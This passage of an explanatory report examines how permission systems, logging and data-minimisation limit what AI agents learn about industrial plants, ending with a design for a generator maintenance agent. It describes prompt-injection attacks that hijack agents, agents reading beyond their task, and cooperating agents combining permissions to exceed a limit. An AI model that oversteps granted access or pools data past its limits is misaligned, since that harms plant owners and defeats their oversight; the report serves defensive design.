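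Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, comes closer to addressing the hazard. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, among the frameworks that remain relevant to agents. The catalog's AC-23 control is meant to prevent unauthorized data mining, the search for patterns in large datasets. NIST suggests limiting how many queries a user can make and how often, restricting the types of answers, using differential privacy and alerting staff to unusual queries. These measures could limit what an agent accumulates through reading, as well as which records it can open.

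NIST does not include AC-23 in its baselines, the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an organization has to choose to add it. The control also covers only "unauthorized" data mining, which is a problem because a maintenance agent has permission to look for patterns in large sets of data as part of its job.

### How permission systems treat reading

Permission software for agents usually sits between an agent and its tools and decides whether to allow each call. One aim is to replace all-or-nothing access. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a user who has to give an agent access to a whole calendar just to have it add one event. Their system can instead grant access to part of a service or web page.

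*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) introduced SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework in which a central policy decides what is allowed, so an agent can't grant itself more permissions. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy and whether it is personal. The output labels draw on the Biba and Bell–LaPadula models.

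SEAgent tracks how information moves between users, agents, databases and tools, and compares each path with its rules. One rule stops unfiltered outside content from leading to a sensitive write, and another stops sensitive personal data from reaching an email tool. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that use hidden instructions to hijack an agent, the attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent, which also stopped every attack on a second benchmark. But these attacks were meant to make the agent do something, and Ji and colleagues assume that an agent goes beyond its task only if hostile input prompts it to. A tool that returns pump pressures would probably be labeled as a low-sensitivity read of non-personal data, and none of the published rules would stop an agent from calling it a million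 times.

SEAgent's memory also retains what the agent has read. After each round of work, SEAgent clears the agent's context, the text the model is working from, so that old malicious instructions can't influence later requests. But it stores all past requests and tool responses, and a language model picks relevant entries from that store for the next round.

*Ajar* measured excess permission more directly. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, took AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and asked five permission systems whether they would allow calls that the tasks did not need. They then calculated

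leakage = (weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (weight of unneeded calls offered)

A reversible read or draft has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that affects money or another person has a weight of 27. Allowing 27 unnecessary reads therefore counts as much as allowing one unauthorized payment. This weighting may suit an office assistant, but it mostly ignores the possibility that many reads together reveal something important.

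Two of the five systems had leakage scores within 0.009 of each other, yet the slightly stricter one's task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher, so tight permissions don't have to make an agent much less useful. The results are less reliable for reads, though, because AgentDojo's own checks cover only what has changed and could not confirm whether a read was necessary. Sharma and colleagues had to decide this from the list of tools each task required.

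In three of the five systems, including AC4A, whether a request was allowed did not depend on what the agent had already done. This is a serious weakness for telemetry, because an agent can combine readings from separate requests. In theory, 81 noise-free readings can be enough to identify a system with twenty states. A rule that allows 50 readings per request would not protect such a system, because an agent could collect 100 readings in two requests.

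Some newer designs keep a history. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes several of the systems in this table.

| System | What it checks | What it keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| AC4A | Access to parts of a service or web page | Nothing that affects later decisions |
| Progent | Tool calls and their arguments | A policy for the task, updated as results arrive |
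| SEAgent | The path information takes | The current round and any stored entries it brings back |
| Bounded Agents | Combinations of actions | The session's history and budgets |
| GAAP | Disclosure of user data | Disclosures across tasks |

Bounded Agents comes closest to limiting accumulated reading, because an owner could set a budget for how many readings an agent retrieves in a session. But the agent might get a new budget in the next session. GAAP keeps its history across tasks, but it tracks what the agent discloses, not what it has learned. Neither estimates how well the agent could model the system.

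A budget also has to cover cooperating agents as a group. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorizes one purchase, but the agent passes the job to two others, each allowed to buy one item. Each obeys its own limit, but together they buy two. Similarly, two agents that each read half of a plant's signals could pool what they learn. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by different agents in a company may combine in this way.

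Revoking an agent's permission blocks future reads, as Zhou and Zhang point out, but information the agent has already stored needs separate controls.

Information-flow control labels data and tracks the labels as a program uses the data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes it as the best match for leaks that build up over several steps. However, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls tracking labels through a language model an open challenge. Even perfect tracking might not help with telemetry, because a conclusion drawn only from low-sensitivity readings would normally be labeled low-sensitivity too.

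It may be more effective to return less data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege should cover how much output a tool returns to the model. The position paper *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes redacting or summarizing information instead of only allowing or refusing access. A tool might report that a bearing is four degrees hotter than usual for the current load, instead of returning a month of temperatures. The agent could still diagnose the fault, but would have much less data for building a model of the system.

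An owner who can't prevent accumulation might still measure it, though ordinary logs aren't always enough. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) showed that the same log may fit several answers about which actions belonged to which assignment. In one simulated workflow, one way of grouping the logs typically recovered only 6% of an assignment's events. Other ways recovered all of them but could not reliably separate them from unrelated events.

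Their solution is a gateway that tags each tool call with an identifier for the assignment and links any helper agents to that assignment. The owner can then list everything the agents accessed. The gateway records reads but doesn't prevent them, and it misses any call that bypasses it. Both researchers work at Splunk, which sells software for analyzing logs.

### The case for sharing data

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is open design, which holds that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. A plant's behavior is harder to keep secret than a password because vendors, contractors and former employees may know it. The owner also usually can't change it after a leak.

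Relying on secrecy can also delay a real repair. If a wrong command can wreck a pump, the owner can install a safety device that blocks the command. The device protects the pump from an attacker who knows everything about it and from an operator who makes a mistake.

Defenders also need to know the plant well. According to the OT principles from ASD's ACSC, the more a business knows about itself, the better it can prevent and respond to an attack. Dragos's figures on how quickly companies contain ransomware also suggest that broad visibility into systems helps, though Dragos is a vendor. The agencies add that staff need usable ways to share data, or they may save it in inappropriate places to finish their work. Similarly, an engineer whose diagnostic agent can't open a drawing might paste it into a public chatbot.

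Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, expects network companies to treat their data as "presumed open", which means sharing it unless they find a specific reason not to, such as privacy or security. Even then, they should consider removing or combining details before withholding the data. With this data, developers can see where the network has spare capacity to connect solar farms or car chargers, and researchers can check the companies' plans.

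These arguments are strong against relying on secrecy alone and against restricting all data equally, but weaker against limiting what one agent can read. Saltzer and Schroeder list both open design and least privilege as design principles. The two are compatible, just as a lock's design can be public even though few people have a key. Defenders can have a wide view of a plant without giving any one account permanent access to all its data. For example, the owner could widen an agent's access for a few hours during an emergency.

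Ofgem's policy also allows exceptions for security, and a map of spare capacity is very different from a substation's protection settings. Fioretto and colleagues' simulated attacks on power grids suggest that keeping some data secret can matter, though secrecy should never be the only defense. But withholding data from an agent achieves little if anyone can download the same data publicly.

### A maintenance agent for a generator

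Guidance from CISA and its partners includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts when an industrial generator will need maintenance. The system should detect likely failures 30 days ahead, reduce downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. It needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and must process large amounts of operational technology (OT) data in near-real time. The owner has to protect the collected data and log all access to it.

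The example lists only one risk, that a wrong prediction could lead someone to replace equipment too early. It omits the risk, described elsewhere in the same document, that attackers could use the collected data. It also doesn't specify which signals the system should read or how much history it needs. The limits below are one way to fill those gaps, and they are mostly inference.

| Choice | What the agent gets | Basis for the limit |
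|---|---|---|
| Signals | Vibration, temperatures and load | Inference from the faults it has to predict |
| Detail | Hourly summaries | Agencies prefer summaries; the hourly interval is inference |
| Delay | One export a day | Inference from the 30-day goal |
| History | 13 months | Inference |
| Documents | Sensor list, maintenance records and maintenance manual | Agencies' ranking of data; the exact selection is inference |
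| Memory | Predictions and what technicians found | Inference |
| Connections | A one-way export and no outside communication | Agency and industry advice |

The owner should first ask whether the job needs a language-model agent. The agencies advise checking whether established technology would be enough, and they list predictive maintenance as a typical use of conventional machine learning. A conventional program inside the plant could analyze the detailed readings and export one health score a day for each component. An agent could then draft a work plan from the scores and maintenance records, which would keep its read scope very narrow. The limits in the table apply if the owner wants the agent to interpret measurements itself.

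The choice of signals depends on which faults develop over weeks, such as a worn bearing, a clogged cooler or aging insulation. To recognize them, the agent needs vibration readings, several temperatures and the generator's load. It needs the load because a hot winding means little unless the agent knows how hard the generator was working. But load and temperature together are a record of an input and an output, so the agent will learn something about how the generator heats up. The owner can't prevent this without making the agent much less useful. The owner can, however, leave out breaker positions, control commands and readings from other generators, which would do little to help detect a worn bearing but would reveal a lot about how the parts of the plant work together.

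Software in the plant can reduce the vibration readings to a few hourly figures, such as the overall strength of the vibration and its strength at the frequencies that bearing damage affects. For temperature and load, an hourly average and maximum may be enough, since the maximum preserves brief peaks that the average would hide. A signal read once a second then produces 8,760 summaries a year instead of about 31.5 million readings. As with household electricity data, hourly summaries would hide short events much better than lasting behavior.

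The agent probably doesn't need near-real-time data. If the goal is 30 days' warning, a daily export shortens that warning by about one day. The delay would also make stolen data less useful for timing an attack. The generator's own alarms and automatic protection have to handle faults that develop within minutes, with or without an agent.

Thirteen months of history would let the agent compare each month with the same month a year earlier, when the weather and load were probably similar. But one generator may run for years without a bearing failure, so engineers may need records from many machines to train a predictive model. They could train it on a separate system and give the agent only the model's predictions. Since the model may retain process values, the owner should protect it as carefully as the records it was trained on.

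The limit on documents has the most support, because agencies rank engineering configuration data as the most valuable to attackers, and intruders have repeatedly taken it. The agent should therefore not have access to logic diagrams, network drawings or protection settings. It should have access to maintenance records, because knowledge of past faults more than doubled the number of failures that GPT-5.2 solved in Gopal and Krishnan's test. If a diagnosis requires a drawing, an engineer can look at it or give the agent access for that case only. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some standards for connecting agents to tools already let users grant one-time access to sensitive information.

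The agent could start each assessment with a clean context and a short record of its earlier predictions, the reasons for them and what technicians found. This would let it learn from its mistakes without keeping every reading. The record should leave out any estimate of the conditions that would make the generator fail or trip. Entries could expire after a set time unless an engineer renews them, though the agent may repeat an old mistake if a useful correction expires.

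The agent's connections could create what Frontier Model Forum describes as a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The agent already has access to private data, and contractors' maintenance notes could expose it to untrusted content. The simplest protection is to block outside communication, so that the agent can send its recommendations only to the plant's maintenance planner.

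CISA also describes monitoring a read-only maintenance system by logging all its inputs and outputs and raising an alarm for unusual predictions. This would help staff notice when the system gives bad advice. To notice when it reads too much, they would also need a running total, for each signal, of the data it has retrieved over months.

The owner can test whether these limits make the agent miss failures before adopting them. Engineers could run the agent twice on each past failure, once with all the available data and once with the limited set. If the agent predicts a failure with all the data but misses it with the limited set, they can restore the signal or detail that made the difference. The protection that the limits provide is harder to test. Engineers could use a simulator to compare how well agents with each set of data predict the effects of new disturbances.
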